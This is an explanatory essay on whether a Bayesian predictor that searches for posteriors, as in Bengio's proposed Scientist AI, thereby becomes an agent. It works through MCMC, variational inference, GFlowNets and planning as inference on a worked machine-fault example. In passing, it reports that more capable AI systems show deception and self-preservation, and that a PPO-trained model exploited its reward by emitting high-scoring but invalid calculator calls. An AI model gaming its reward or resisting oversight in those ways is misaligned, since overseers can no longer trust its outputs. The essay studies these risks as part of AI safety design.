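# Whether Computing a Posterior by Search Makes a Predictor an Agent

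## Posterior probabilities, and why a predictor may have to search for them

In AI safety research, a predictor is a system whose only output is a probability, or a sample, in answer to a query. A user supplies evidence and a statement, and the predictor estimates how probable the statement is. Researchers have long discussed such systems, often called oracles, as an alternative to agents, which observe their surroundings and act on them to achieve goals. Much of the current interest comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk at the ICLR conference on machine learning, he argued that AI systems show more deception and self-preservation as they become better at reasoning and planning, and proposed a non-agentic system as a safer path.

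The correct probability is a well-defined number, but computing it exactly usually takes too much computation. Such a predictor may therefore have to go through candidate explanations step by step, scoring each one and concentrating on those that score well. A chess program chooses its moves by a procedure that looks much the same. If a system built only to predict has to search for its answers, has it become the kind of system its designers wanted to replace?

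### Bayes' rule and a machine with three possible faults

Suppose a machine has exactly one of three faults: a loose belt, a worn bearing or a cracked gear. Based on repair records for machines of the same type, the probabilities of these faults before anyone has examined this machine are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. These are the priors. The evidence is that the machine is making a grinding noise. The probability of such a noise is 0.1 if the belt is loose, 0.4 if the bearing is worn and 0.9 if the gear is cracked. These are the likelihoods, the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis. Likelihoods need not add up to one, and these add up to 1.4, because each is conditional on a different hypothesis.

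Bayes' rule combines priors and likelihoods into the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis once the evidence has come in:

P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / Σ P(h′) × P(e | h′)

Here h is a hypothesis, e is the evidence, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses h′.

| Fault | Prior | Likelihood of the noise | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose belt | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
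| Worn bearing | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Cracked gear | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.375 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.24 | 1.0 |

The cracked gear started as the least probable fault and is now the most probable. But its lead is small, and a mechanic who replaced the gear because of the noise alone would be wrong more often than right.

Most queries concern something other than the hypotheses. The owner of the machine may want to know whether it will stop before the evening. Suppose the chance is 0.05 with a loose belt, 0.2 with a worn bearing and 0.8 with a cracked gear. The Bayesian answer weights each figure by the posterior probability of its fault and adds the results, giving 0.38. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive. A system that kept only the leading hypothesis, a cracked gear, would answer 0.8. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic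 Risks*, give this averaging as a safety reason for the Bayesian approach, because when two explanations fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, the average still reflects the danger, while a system that picks one explanation may miss it.

### When the sum grows too long

The example takes three products and one addition to solve. Suppose instead that the machine has 30 parts, each either sound or faulty. Each hypothesis is then a complete list of which parts are faulty, and there are 2^30 such lists, or about 1.07 billion. A computer can still check them all. But each additional part doubles the number of lists, and with 60 parts, a computer that checked a billion lists per second would need more than 36 years to answer one query.

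The problem becomes hard when the unknowns interact. If the parts failed independently and each had its own gauge, 30 separate sums of two terms would be enough. But all the parts contribute to a single noise, and a worn bearing may account for a sound that would otherwise suggest a cracked gear, so the probability of a cracked gear depends on the state of all the other parts. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with wet grass. It is easy to say how probable wet grass is when it rains, but finding how probable rain is when the grass is wet requires a sum over snow, sleet, sprinklers and every other circumstance that the question leaves unstated. This kind of sum is called marginalisation.

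Answers can be hard to compute even when the theory of the world is simple. The same paper gives the example of the board game Go, whose rules fit on one page of code although nobody can compute optimal play. A general-purpose predictor also has no fixed list of unknowns. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, describes a system with a variable for each of the exponentially many properties of the world that a short piece of natural language can express.

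Rearranging the sum can sometimes shorten it. The determinant and the permanent of an n-by-n table of numbers both have a term for every way of pairing rows with columns, and they differ only in the signs of the terms. Small circuits of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant, but Anthropic and OpenAI each proved in November 2026 that no such circuits exist for the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the size of the circuit has to grow faster than any polynomial in n, though the proofs do not show that it grows exponentially. Some inference problems involve computing a permanent. For example, if a radar picks up n signals from n aircraft and nobody knows which signal belongs to which aircraft, the total probability of the signals is a permanent, up to a constant factor.

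No one has proved that hard queries must take exponential time. Even P ≠ NP, a weaker claim, remains unproved, and *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The refutation has had no practical effect so far, since Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10,000 variables. Worst cases are also a poor guide to ordinary ones. Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that current tools solve or closely approximate many practical instances of problems that students once learned to give up on. A predictor may therefore be able to get good approximations on many queries, and the question is how it obtains them.

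### Paying in advance or paying for each query

One method moves the computation into training. For the three-fault machine, a programmer could simulate a hundred thousand breakdowns, drawing each fault from the priors and each noise from the likelihoods, and train a neural network to output the fault probabilities for a given noise. After enough training, the network returns something close to 0.29, 0.33 and 0.375 in one pass, with no explicit sum. This is called amortised inference because the computation done in training serves all later queries. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) defines an amortised algorithm as one that, once run, allows inference for any observation without heavy computation. Its example is the merger of two black holes, where an immediate estimate from the gravitational waves would leave time to point other instruments at the event.

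The alternative is per-query computation, in which the system runs extra steps for each query. It might propose a combination of faulty parts, score it by prior and likelihood, then change one part and score the new combination. The system has to repeat this work for every new noise, but all the work goes into diagnosing that noise.

Using one shared network for every query makes inference faster but less accurate. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) describes the resulting loss, called the amortisation gap, as the mismatch between the shared network's output for a case and the best approximation of the same form for that case alone. Finite training adds further error. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) observes that practitioners have limited simulations and time, and that even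 their best networks can deviate systematically from the true posterior.

Better networks can close part of the gap without search. In the setting of *Three Costs*, the gap shrinks with the square of the number of observations when the network uses a richer summary of the data, but only in proportion to that number when it uses a plain average. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) obtains a smaller gap by using a second network to adjust the first to each input. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, trained a single network that handles many different priors and likelihoods, with much less computation per query than methods that start afresh for each problem. An optional round of sampling after the network's output can still improve accuracy. These results are for small statistical models, and Ko and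 Domke's network always outputs a bell-shaped distribution, which fits badly when several quite different explanations are plausible.

The depth of the network sets a different limit. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, sends its input through a fixed number of layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates a 2023 theorem that one pass through such a network amounts to a circuit of constant depth. A longer input adds parallel work but no sequential steps.

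Some questions need those steps. For example, the machine's manual might list, in scrambled order, which part drives which, and the query might ask for the last part in the chain that begins at the motor. The obvious method is to follow the chain link by link, and even the known shortcuts take more steps as the chain gets longer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that if the circuit classes TC0 and NC1 differ, as complexity theorists conjecture, a transformer of constant depth cannot solve a problem of this type in one pass for chains of every length. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) calls problems "inherently serial" when no shallow parallel computation solves them, and assumes, as most theorists do, that some otherwise easy problems are of this kind.

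Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit, because each step becomes input for the next pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) uses this to explain why a language model should need a chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, for tasks that require a lot of sequential work. According to the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a transformer of fixed size can in principle perform any computation if it is allowed to generate enough steps.

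These results concern inputs of growing length and rest on unproved conjectures. For any one size of query, a deep enough network could compute the answer in a single pass, and many everyday queries may need little depth. The results support the modest claim that a network of fixed depth will give poor or vague answers to some queries that it could answer well with more steps. Extra steps help less with the long sum. A chain of 30 links needs at most 30 steps, but 60 interacting parts give 10^18 combinations, too many to cover in any realistic number of steps. A per-query method therefore has to search for the few combinations that carry most of the probability.

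### The Scientist AI

The question matters most for the Scientist AI, a predictor that Bengio and a large group of colleagues have proposed and that LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded, is trying to build. The group offers the design as a safer and still useful alternative to AI agents, so it must not be an agent itself. In the talk on agency and predictive power, Bengio compares the Scientist AI with the laws of physics, which yield predictions without favouring any outcome. The comparison fits the posterior, a mathematical quantity fixed by the prior and the data, but it less clearly fits the procedure that approximates the posterior.

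The February 2025 paper divides the system into a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates causal theories that explain the observations and weights each theory by its prior times its likelihood. The prior falls exponentially with the length of the theory's description. The inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X, in principle averaged over all the theories. Since nobody can enumerate the theories, Bengio and colleagues propose amortised inference, in which a neural network would do the averaging after training largely on synthetic cases from the world model.

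*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system built around a Predictor, a network that estimates the posterior probability of a statement in a given context. A preparatory stage rewrites the training data so that "someone claimed x" and "x" have different syntax, which lets the system treat the truth of x as an open question. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, and no training signal depends on the effects of its deployed predictions, which is the core of the paper's safety argument. A Scaffold, which is ordinary code, calls the Predictor and decides what to release. It includes a Guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated risk of harm too far.

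The remaining component, the Explainer, is a trained generative model that adds computation for each query. The Predictor can answer in one pass, which Bengio and colleagues liken to fast, intuitive human thinking. Alternatively, the Explainer can first propose a small set of latent statements, which bear on the query but whose truth nobody has observed. For a mathematical conjecture, such a statement might be a sketch of a proof. The Predictor samples truth values for these statements and uses them to estimate the answer, and the system averages the results over several such sets. Bengio and colleagues use this procedure because exact marginalisation over all possible latent statements is intractable.

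For the noisy machine, ten rounds might produce a loose belt three times, a worn bearing three times and a cracked gear four times. Averaging the corresponding chances that the machine stops before the evening then gives 0.395, close to the exact 0.38. The method is attractive because the number of rounds can stay at ten even if the machine has 60 interacting parts. Its weakness is that the result depends on which statements come up. If the cracked gear never does, the average is near 0.13, and the owner hears that the machine will probably last the day.

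Bengio and colleagues have planned for run-time search from the beginning. The 2025 paper concedes that a network with finite resources cannot give the most accurate answer to every query, and proposes a "variable-time component" that would spend additional time on explanations, arguments and proofs. It is unknown how much time a hard query would take, and the 2026 paper leaves measuring the errors due to limited computation to future work. Bengio and colleagues name the chains of thought of recent language models and the tree search of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, as precedents for the extra computation. AlphaGo's tree search looks for moves that win the game, so one of the two precedents is a planning algorithm.

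## How an inference loop works: sampling, variational optimization and hypothesis search

To find the few combinations that have most of the probability, a program can move from one hypothesis to another and record which ones it visits, adjust a guessed distribution until it fits the evidence, or generate whole explanations and weight them. The three-fault machine is small enough that we can run each method by hand and compare the result with the exact posterior, which is 0.29 for the loose belt, 0.33 for the worn bearing and 0.375 for the cracked gear.

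### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a random walk through the hypotheses in which each step depends only on the current position. The rule for each step ensures that, in the long run, the walk visits every hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability. Nicholas Metropolis and four colleagues published the best-known version in 1953 for use in physics.

The Metropolis algorithm needs a prior, a likelihood, the evidence and any hypothesis to start from. At each step it proposes another hypothesis h′ at random and moves there from the current hypothesis h with probability

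A(h → h′) = min(1, [P(h′) × P(e | h′)] / [P(h) × P(e | h)])

The algorithm always accepts a proposal that scores at least as well as the current hypothesis, and it sometimes accepts a worse one. When it rejects a proposal, it keeps the current hypothesis and records it again. The acceptance formula holds when proposing h′ from h is as likely as proposing h from h′. The later Metropolis–Hastings version corrects for cases where these probabilities differ.

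Suppose the walk starts at the cracked gear, whose prior times likelihood is 0.09, and each proposal is one of the other two faults, chosen by a coin flip. The first proposal is the loose belt, which scores 0.07, so the acceptance probability is 0.07/0.09, or about 0.78. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, gets 0.52, and moves to the belt. The next proposal is the worn bearing, which is certain to be accepted because its score of 0.08 is higher than the belt's. The third proposal is the belt again. Its acceptance probability is now 0.07/0.08, or 0.875, but the random number is 0.93, so the walk stays at the bearing. The recorded sequence is gear, belt, bearing, bearing.

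The rule keeps the right proportions because the walk moves equally often in each direction between any two faults. In 2,400 steps at the posterior proportions, the walk is at the belt 700 times and at the gear 900 times. At the belt, the coin proposes the gear about 350 times, and the walk moves there every time. At the gear, the coin proposes the belt about 450 times, and the walk moves there seven times in nine, which is also about 350 moves. The walk reaches these proportions quickly. Four steps after starting at the cracked gear, it has a 0.29 chance of being at the belt, 0.33 at the bearing and 0.38 at the gear.

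None of these steps used 0.24, the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule. Gimperlein and Oberguggenberger (2026), in *A pedestrian's approach to Bayesian methods for inverse problems*, name this as the algorithm's advantage, since it needs only the ratio of two scores. With 60 interacting parts, the sum has 10^18 terms, but a Metropolis step still compares two products. The algorithm is simple enough that *Bayesian Computing in the Undergraduate Statistics Curriculum* (2020) describes a classroom exercise in which students run it on the numbers 1 to 5 with coin flips and a random number generator.

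The output is the list of visited hypotheses without the burn-in, the early stretch in which the walk still depends on its starting point. In one example, Gimperlein and Oberguggenberger infer a spring's properties from its measured velocities, and the burn-in takes fewer than 300 steps. The rest of the list serves as a sample from the posterior. For the noisy machine, about three-eighths of the entries are cracked gears, and the other faults also appear roughly in proportion to their posterior probabilities. Returning only the best-scoring hypothesis visited would be a different procedure with its own risks.

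The main practical danger is that the walk gets stuck. For example, the posterior for a second machine might give 0.495 to a worn bearing alone, 0.495 to a cracked gear alone, and 0.005 each to both faults and to neither. If each proposal changes the state of one part, the walk can get from one likely explanation to the other only through an unlikely one, and it accepts a move to an unlikely one about once in 100 attempts. A switch between the likely explanations therefore takes about 200 steps on average. A walk of 50 steps will most likely never reach the second explanation, and its record will then make the first look nearly certain.

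Statisticians check for this in two ways. Gimperlein and Oberguggenberger explain that two late stretches of the walk should have the same distribution, and that the share of accepted proposals should be near 44% for a single unknown and near 23% for several. The acceptance rate would show that the walk above was stuck. In a larger problem, however, a walk can move freely among variants of one explanation, pass both checks and still miss a very different explanation. More steps also don't correct a wrong likelihood or a wrong model of the machine, an error that Gimperlein and Oberguggenberger say cannot be controlled.

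### Variational inference

Variational inference starts from the same prior, likelihood and evidence, along with a guess q, which is a distribution over the hypotheses chosen from a family of easy-to-handle distributions. The loop proposes a small change to q, keeps the change if q fits better, and repeats until the fit stops improving. It then outputs the final q.

The natural measure of misfit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the posterior, KL(q ‖ posterior) = Σ q(h) log [q(h) / P(h | e)]. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. But nobody can compute it without the posterior, which is the unknown. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, explain the standard way round this, which is to maximise a different quantity, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

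ELBO(q) = Σ q(h) log [P(h) × P(e | h)] − Σ q(h) log q(h)

The first term is higher when q favours hypotheses with a high prior times likelihood. The second, with its minus sign, is the entropy of q, which is higher when q spreads its probability widely. A short rearrangement gives

log P(e) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ posterior)

The left side is the log evidence, the logarithm of the total probability of the noise. For the three faults it is log 0.24, or −1.43, and it doesn't depend on q. Any increase in the ELBO therefore reduces the divergence by the same amount. Since the divergence is never negative, the ELBO can't exceed the log evidence.

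| Guess q (belt, bearing, gear) | ELBO | Misfit to the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 (certain of the gear) | −2.41 | 0.98 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 (the prior) | −1.81 | 0.38 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −1.54 | 0.11 |
| 0.29, 0.33, 0.375 (the posterior) | −1.43 | 0 |

A loop that starts from the prior raises the score from −1.81 to −1.43 and stops there. This is literally optimization, because the procedure pushes an objective as high as it will go. The objective measures how well a distribution fits. A distribution that puts all its probability on the most probable fault gets the worst score in the table, below even a guess that ignores the noise.

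That protection depends on the family q comes from. With many unknowns, a common choice is the mean-field family, which treats every unknown as independent of the others. On the second machine, where either the bearing or the gear is faulty but hardly ever both, no mean-field distribution can represent "one or the other". Two mean-field distributions tie for the highest ELBO, and each gives about 0.98 to a different explanation, although each explanation has a true probability of 0.495. The starting guess determines which distribution the loop finds. Blei and colleagues note that variational inference generally underestimates the spread of the posterior, and that this follows from its objective. A predictor built this way could be badly overconfident without having anything like a motive.

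They also compare variational inference with MCMC, whose samples are guaranteed to become exact in the limit. Variational inference can only find the best member of its family of distributions, but it is usually faster. They would use MCMC on a small data set that took 20 years to collect, and variational inference to fit a model to a billion documents for a search engine.

A language model can run the loop afresh for each query. In *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (0.2 billion parameters) whose written solutions depend on a set of hidden numbers called a latent thought vector. Given a question, the system takes 16 optimization steps to fit a distribution over this vector. It then writes a solution, refits the distribution to the question and solution together, and writes again. On GSM8K, a set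 of grade-school math problems, 30 rounds raised accuracy from 25.9% to 31.5%.

In the last step, the system departs from Bayesian inference by keeping only the solution with the highest likelihood. Kong and colleagues explain that this works because their training data consist of near-expert solutions, so a likely solution is usually a sound one. They warn that with noisier data, a likely solution might repeat a common mistake.

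### Searching through explanations

A general-purpose predictor needs hypotheses richer than a list of faulty parts, such as programs, theories or arguments in ordinary language. The usual loop for these proposes some candidates, scores each one and reweights them. If r(h) is the probability that the proposal method generates candidate h, the weight is

w(h) = P(h) × P(e | h) / r(h)

Dividing by r(h) corrects for how often each candidate is proposed, since one that comes up often should count for less each time. When the proposals come from the prior, r(h) and P(h) cancel and the weight is just the likelihood. For the noisy machine, ten draws in exact proportion to the prior would be seven belts, two bearings and one gear. The likelihoods add up to 0.7 for the belts, 0.8 for the bearings and 0.9 for the gear, and dividing each sum by the total of 2.4 gives the posterior.

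Only one of those ten draws was a cracked gear, the most probable fault. With 60 parts, draws from the prior could easily miss every combination that explains the noise. The problem is worse for long candidates, such as programs or arguments, because they can go wrong at any point. To address this, Sequential Monte Carlo builds many candidates in parallel, weights the unfinished versions as they grow, and replaces low-weight ones with copies of high-weight ones. *Power-SMC* (2026) applies the method to language models, extending a batch of candidate answers one token, or word fragment, at a time.

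Another solution is to train the proposer. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, a paper with Bengio among its authors, treat a chain of thought as a latent variable, an unobserved step between a question X and an answer Y. One of their examples begins with a hungry cat (X) and ends with a sleepy cat that is no longer hungry (Y). The missing step Z might be that the cat ate a mouse. The probability of the answer is a sum over every possible chain:

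p(Y | X) = Σ p(Z | X) × p(Y | X, Z)

Here p(Z | X) acts as the prior and p(Y | X, Z) as the likelihood, so the posterior over chains is proportional to their product. A language model can easily compute this product for a given chain. Sampling chains from the posterior is much harder, because the model writes from left to right and would have to choose each word of Z to fit an ending it has not reached.

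Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the model for this task with a generative flow network objective, or GFlowNet. Such an objective trains a sampler to draw each candidate with probability proportional to a score R, which here is the probability that the original language model gives to the question, chain and answer together. The scores need not add up to one. If q is the sampler's distribution, then for any two candidates a and b, q(a)/q(b) should equal R(a)/R(b), and training reduces the penalty

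(log [q(a) / q(b)] − log [R(a) / R(b)])²

In the paper, a and b are a longer and a shorter version of the same chain, and the total penalty is a sum over many such pairs. For the noisy machine, if a sampler drew the belt and the gear equally often, the penalty would be (log [0.09/0.07])², about 0.063. The penalty is zero when the sampler draws nine gears for every seven belts. As in the Metropolis rule, the calculation uses only ratios, so it doesn't require the sum over all candidates.

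GFlowNets belong to reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, and the literature calls R a reward. But ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the reward, so with these scores it would produce a sampler that always answers "cracked gear". Hu and colleagues showed the difference by asking a language model for random whole numbers between 0 and 100. The original model's outputs were far from uniform, with a divergence of 3.37. GFlowNet training reduced this to about 0.0001, while proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reward-maximising method, left the outputs heavily skewed.

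They also trained the model to solve sums step by step with a calculator that accepts only two numbers at a time. The training sums had three or four numbers. On sums of five numbers, the GFlowNet version was right 41% of the time, compared with 13% after ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions and 6% after PPO. The PPO model had learned to produce high-scoring sequences that were not valid calculator calls. This is early evidence that training a model to match a score makes it less likely to exploit the score's flaws than training it to maximise the score, though the model had only six billion parameters and the tasks were simple. The advantage also depends on data being scarce. In separating opinions from facts in film reviews, the GFlowNet version did better with 10 or 20 labelled examples, but ordinary fine-tuning was slightly ahead with 50.

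GFlowNet training moves most of the search from query time to training. The trained model writes a chain directly, and for the film reviews the system drew ten chains per review and took a majority vote on the answer. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) reaches the same posterior using an ELBO and a second model that is given a hint of the answer while it writes the chain. Both methods train on recorded answers.

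The Explainer in the Scientist AI design is a trained proposer of this kind. Bengio and colleagues compare its proposals to chains of thought, but each proposal is made up of separate statements and can include a structure showing which statements depend on which. They say the Explainer is there to make computation more efficient, not to be "an independent source of truth", since the Predictor still judges the statements.

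MCMC can also run over written reasoning at query time. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) start from a language model's draft solution, pick a random position, have the model rewrite everything after it, and accept or reject the new version by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. They do this ten times for each block of 192 tokens. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model, on the MATH500 competition problems from 49.6% to 74.8%, but used nearly nine times the usual number of tokens. Simply making the model favour its most likely next words gave 69.0%, so much of the gain is available with less computation.

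Their target is not a posterior but the model's own distribution over texts raised to the fourth power, which exaggerates every preference the model already has. The same operation on the three-fault posterior would raise the probability of the cracked gear from 0.375 to 0.50 with no new evidence. This sharpening helps when likely solutions tend to be right, but *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a case where it did not help. With the same exponent and number of steps, a small Qwen3 model solved 10% of 90 problems from the AIME, a harder mathematics competition. It solved the same number with ordinary sampling, but the share of responses without a final answer was 22.4% with sharpening, up from 12.2%.

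Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, made the method up to 12.6 times faster by rewriting mainly where the model was uncertain. Their loop therefore contains a rule for deciding what to try next.

### Where the steps can run

In Karan and Du's system, an ordinary program runs the loop and calls the network to write and score text. Anyone can read the program to see what the candidates are and how the system scores them. But a network can also carry out several steps of a computation internally, and the code doesn't show what those steps do.

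The first place a transformer could carry out such steps is its stack of layers. Each layer revises the internal representation it receives, so successive layers could in principle update an estimate step by step. In the discussion below the online essay *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, one commenter maintains that transformers do something like this, performing a step of gradient descent on an abstract version of the problem as they run. Another replies that the evidence comes from toy models, in particular a shallow network without the usual nonlinearity, trained on linear regression. What trained networks have learned to do is an empirical question, but the number of layers sets a fixed limit on how many steps they can perform this way.

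Looped language models remove that limit by sending the representation through the same layers repeatedly. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes this as a third way to scale a model, alongside more parameters and more training text, and lists more than a dozen recent variants. In *Learning from Recurrence* (2026), a shared block of layers updates a hidden state, with the original input available on every pass. The number of passes varies randomly during training, around an average of 4, 8 or 32. After training, the user can choose how many passes to run for each query without changing the model.

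Extra passes can partly replace written reasoning. *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) reports results for Koi-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on a combined index of benchmarks. Its estimated score is 18 with one pass, and 26, 28 and 29 with two, three and four. Its written responses are also 21.8%, 29.5% and 32.7% shorter than with a single pass. Most of the benefit comes from the second pass. The results fit the idea that hidden steps do work the model would otherwise write out, but we can't tell from them whether that work resembles sampling, optimization or something else.

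Written reasoning is the third place, and it suits sampling particularly well. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so repeated runs on one question give different chains, which a system can average over. A pass through the layers has no such randomness unless a designer adds it. *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) makes a similar comparison formally and concludes that looped transformers are efficient for deterministic problems that allow parallel computation, while chains of thought make probabilistic inference possible. Written steps are also easier to inspect than hidden ones, although a readable chain doesn't prove that the model reached its answer that way.

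### What the loops have in common

Repeated computation doesn't have to involve search. The essay *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* describes how large models of the world might update by message passing, in which each variable sends a summary of its new state to its neighbours. Seeing a bird outside the window changes a few nearby variables, and the messages die out long before they reach unrelated ones, such as the price of petrol. This process doesn't compare competing hypotheses, though the essay notes that nobody yet knows how to do it for big, complex models.

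The three loops above all have candidates, a score and a form of selection. The candidates are single hypotheses in MCMC, whole distributions in variational inference, and explanations or chains of reasoning in hypothesis search. Selection may mean accepting a move, keeping a better fit or giving a candidate more weight. When the target is the posterior, the score depends only on the prior, the model that supplies the likelihoods and the recorded evidence. The scores for the noisy machine are still 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09 if its owner hopes for a cheap repair. Bengio and colleagues include this in their definition of an honest predictor, whose outputs depend on the prior, the model class and the data, not on any utility function over the effects of an answer.

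The candidates are not actions, either. A hypothesis may describe an action, for example that the operator skipped an oil change, but the loop scores it on whether it would explain the noise. Accepting it changes the computer's memory, not the machine. Karan and Du's sharpened sampling comes closer to choosing actions, because its candidates are texts that the system may output, and it favours early words that lead to likely later ones. They describe this as an "implicit bias towards planning". The score is still the probability of the text under the original model, regardless of what would happen if someone read it.

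Small changes to the score can alter this. Kong and colleagues suggest that future versions of their system could score a thought vector by how likely it is to lead to a correct solution, or by rewards from an external program such as a code compiler. The candidates and the optimization steps could stay much as they are. They call the version that selects among strategies by predicted success "latent planning".

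## How the same computation becomes planning

A programmer can turn the diagnosis of the noisy machine into a choice of repair by changing the model and leaving the search algorithm as it is. Suppose the mechanic has time for one of two repairs. Repair A works with probability 0.9 if the belt is loose and 0.1 if the bearing is worn or the gear is cracked. Repair B works with probability 0.2 if the belt is loose, 0.6 if the bearing is worn and 0.7 if the gear is cracked. The programmer adds to the model a variable for the repair, with equal prior probabilities for A and B, and a variable for success, which is true if the machine runs properly afterwards.

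Each candidate now pairs a fault with a repair. Its score is the fault's prior times its likelihood, as before, multiplied by the probability that the repair succeeds. The two repairs have equal priors, which cancel, so the table omits them.

| Fault | Prior × likelihood | × success with A | × success with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose belt | 0.07 | 0.063 | 0.014 |
| Worn bearing | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.048 |
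| Cracked gear | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.063 |
| Sum | 0.24 | 0.080 | 0.125 |

Dividing the last two sums by 0.24 gives a chance of success of 0.33 with A and 0.52 with B. The program then conditions on success, which means it computes probabilities as if the machine were already known to work. The probability of repair B is then 0.125 divided by the total of 0.205, or 61%, and the probability of A is 39%. The Metropolis walk could sample the six pairs with the same acceptance rule as before. From the cracked gear with B, it would accept a move to the worn bearing with A about one time in eight, because their scores are 0.063 and 0.008.

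These percentages are a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability. A mechanic who chose repairs at random with these probabilities would succeed only 45% of the time, compared with 52% for always choosing B. The programmer can make the policy favor the better repair more strongly by giving success more weight. For example, raising each repair's overall chance of success to the tenth power before comparing them gives B a probability of 99%.

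### Planning as inference

Researchers call this approach planning as inference. Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, treats actions as hidden variables with their own priors and computes their posterior given that the system reaches a goal state within a set number of steps. Toussaint, in *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, likens planning to perception. The methods that compute a posterior over states of the world from sensor data also compute a posterior over actions when the task is to choose one.

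The standard account is a tutorial, Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Levine gives every time step a yes-or-no variable for whether that step was optimal, and sets the probability of "yes" to exp(reward). The reward for using repair A on a loose belt, for example, would be log 0.9, or about −0.11. Conditioning on "yes" at every step then gives

P(path | success) ∝ P(path) × exp(total reward)

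where a path is a whole sequence of states and actions. If every action has a certain result, the possible path with the highest total reward is also the most probable one, and finding it is ordinary planning. Dividing the rewards by a number called the temperature controls how strongly the policy favours the best actions. A temperature of 0.1 has the effect of a tenth power.

The connection between the two problems is much older than these papers. The engineer Rudolf Kalman noticed it in the paper that introduced the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. For linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, the equation for the uncertainty of the estimate has the same form as the equation for the cost of steering. In 2008, Todorov, in *General duality between optimal control and estimation*, showed that Kalman's version depends on those special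 conditions, and found a different one that extends to nonlinear systems:

r(x, t) ∝ exp(−v(x, t))

In control, v is the expected total cost from state x onwards under the best controller, while in estimation, r is the probability of all future measurements given that the system is now in state x. A state that costs the controller 2.3 corresponds to one in which an imagined sensor gives the required reading with probability 0.1, since −log 0.1 is 2.3. The controller avoids high-cost states for the same mathematical reason that the estimator assigns them low probability.

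Control matches estimation only if the controller is penalized for pushing the system away from what it would do if left alone, and the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two behaviours. A formula then gives the best control without an exhaustive search. Todorov points out that control problems are the larger class and only some of them have a counterpart in estimation. So inference software can solve some planning problems exactly, but others need changes to the inference itself.

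### The optimism error

Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of both the faults and the repairs. Among the pairs with repair A, the loose belt accounts for 0.063 out of 0.080, so its probability rises from 0.29 to 0.79. This is the correct probability that the belt was loose if A does work. But it is the wrong belief to act on, because nobody has tried A yet, and wanting it to work is no evidence about the belt. A program that used 0.79 in its next calculation would put the chance of success at 0.73 for A and 0.30 for B, reversing their true order.

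The error can also determine which action the program picks. The example above raised each repair's overall chance of success to the tenth power, which gives the chance that the repair would work on ten machines with independently drawn faults. A programmer might instead raise each of the six success probabilities to the tenth power. This looks like the same adjustment, but it gives A 89%, because it uses the chance of ten successes in a row on this one machine. Such a run is at all likely only when repair A is used on a loose belt, so the calculation selects a convenient fault along with the repair.

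Levine traces the problem to the way the standard calculation values an action with uncertain results:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

Here Q is the value of taking action a in state s, r is the immediate reward, and V(s′) is the value of the next state. Suppose a risky action leads to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1 and to one worth −100 with probability 0.9, while a safe action always leads to a state worth −5. With no immediate reward, the risky action has a value of −2.3 under the formula, higher than the safe action's −5, because the good outcome dominates the sum, as if the agent could partly control its luck.

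Levine's remedy is to hold the world model fixed, so that inference can change the probabilities of actions but not the probabilities of what each action leads to. The formula then becomes Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)], which uses an ordinary average, and the risky action is worth −90. In the repair problem, this means keeping the fault probabilities at 0.29, 0.33 and 0.375 and averaging the log success probabilities over them. Even with every entry raised to the tenth power, B now gets more than 99.9%. Levine shows that the corrected procedure is still a form of variational inference, in which only the action probabilities of the guessed distribution can vary.

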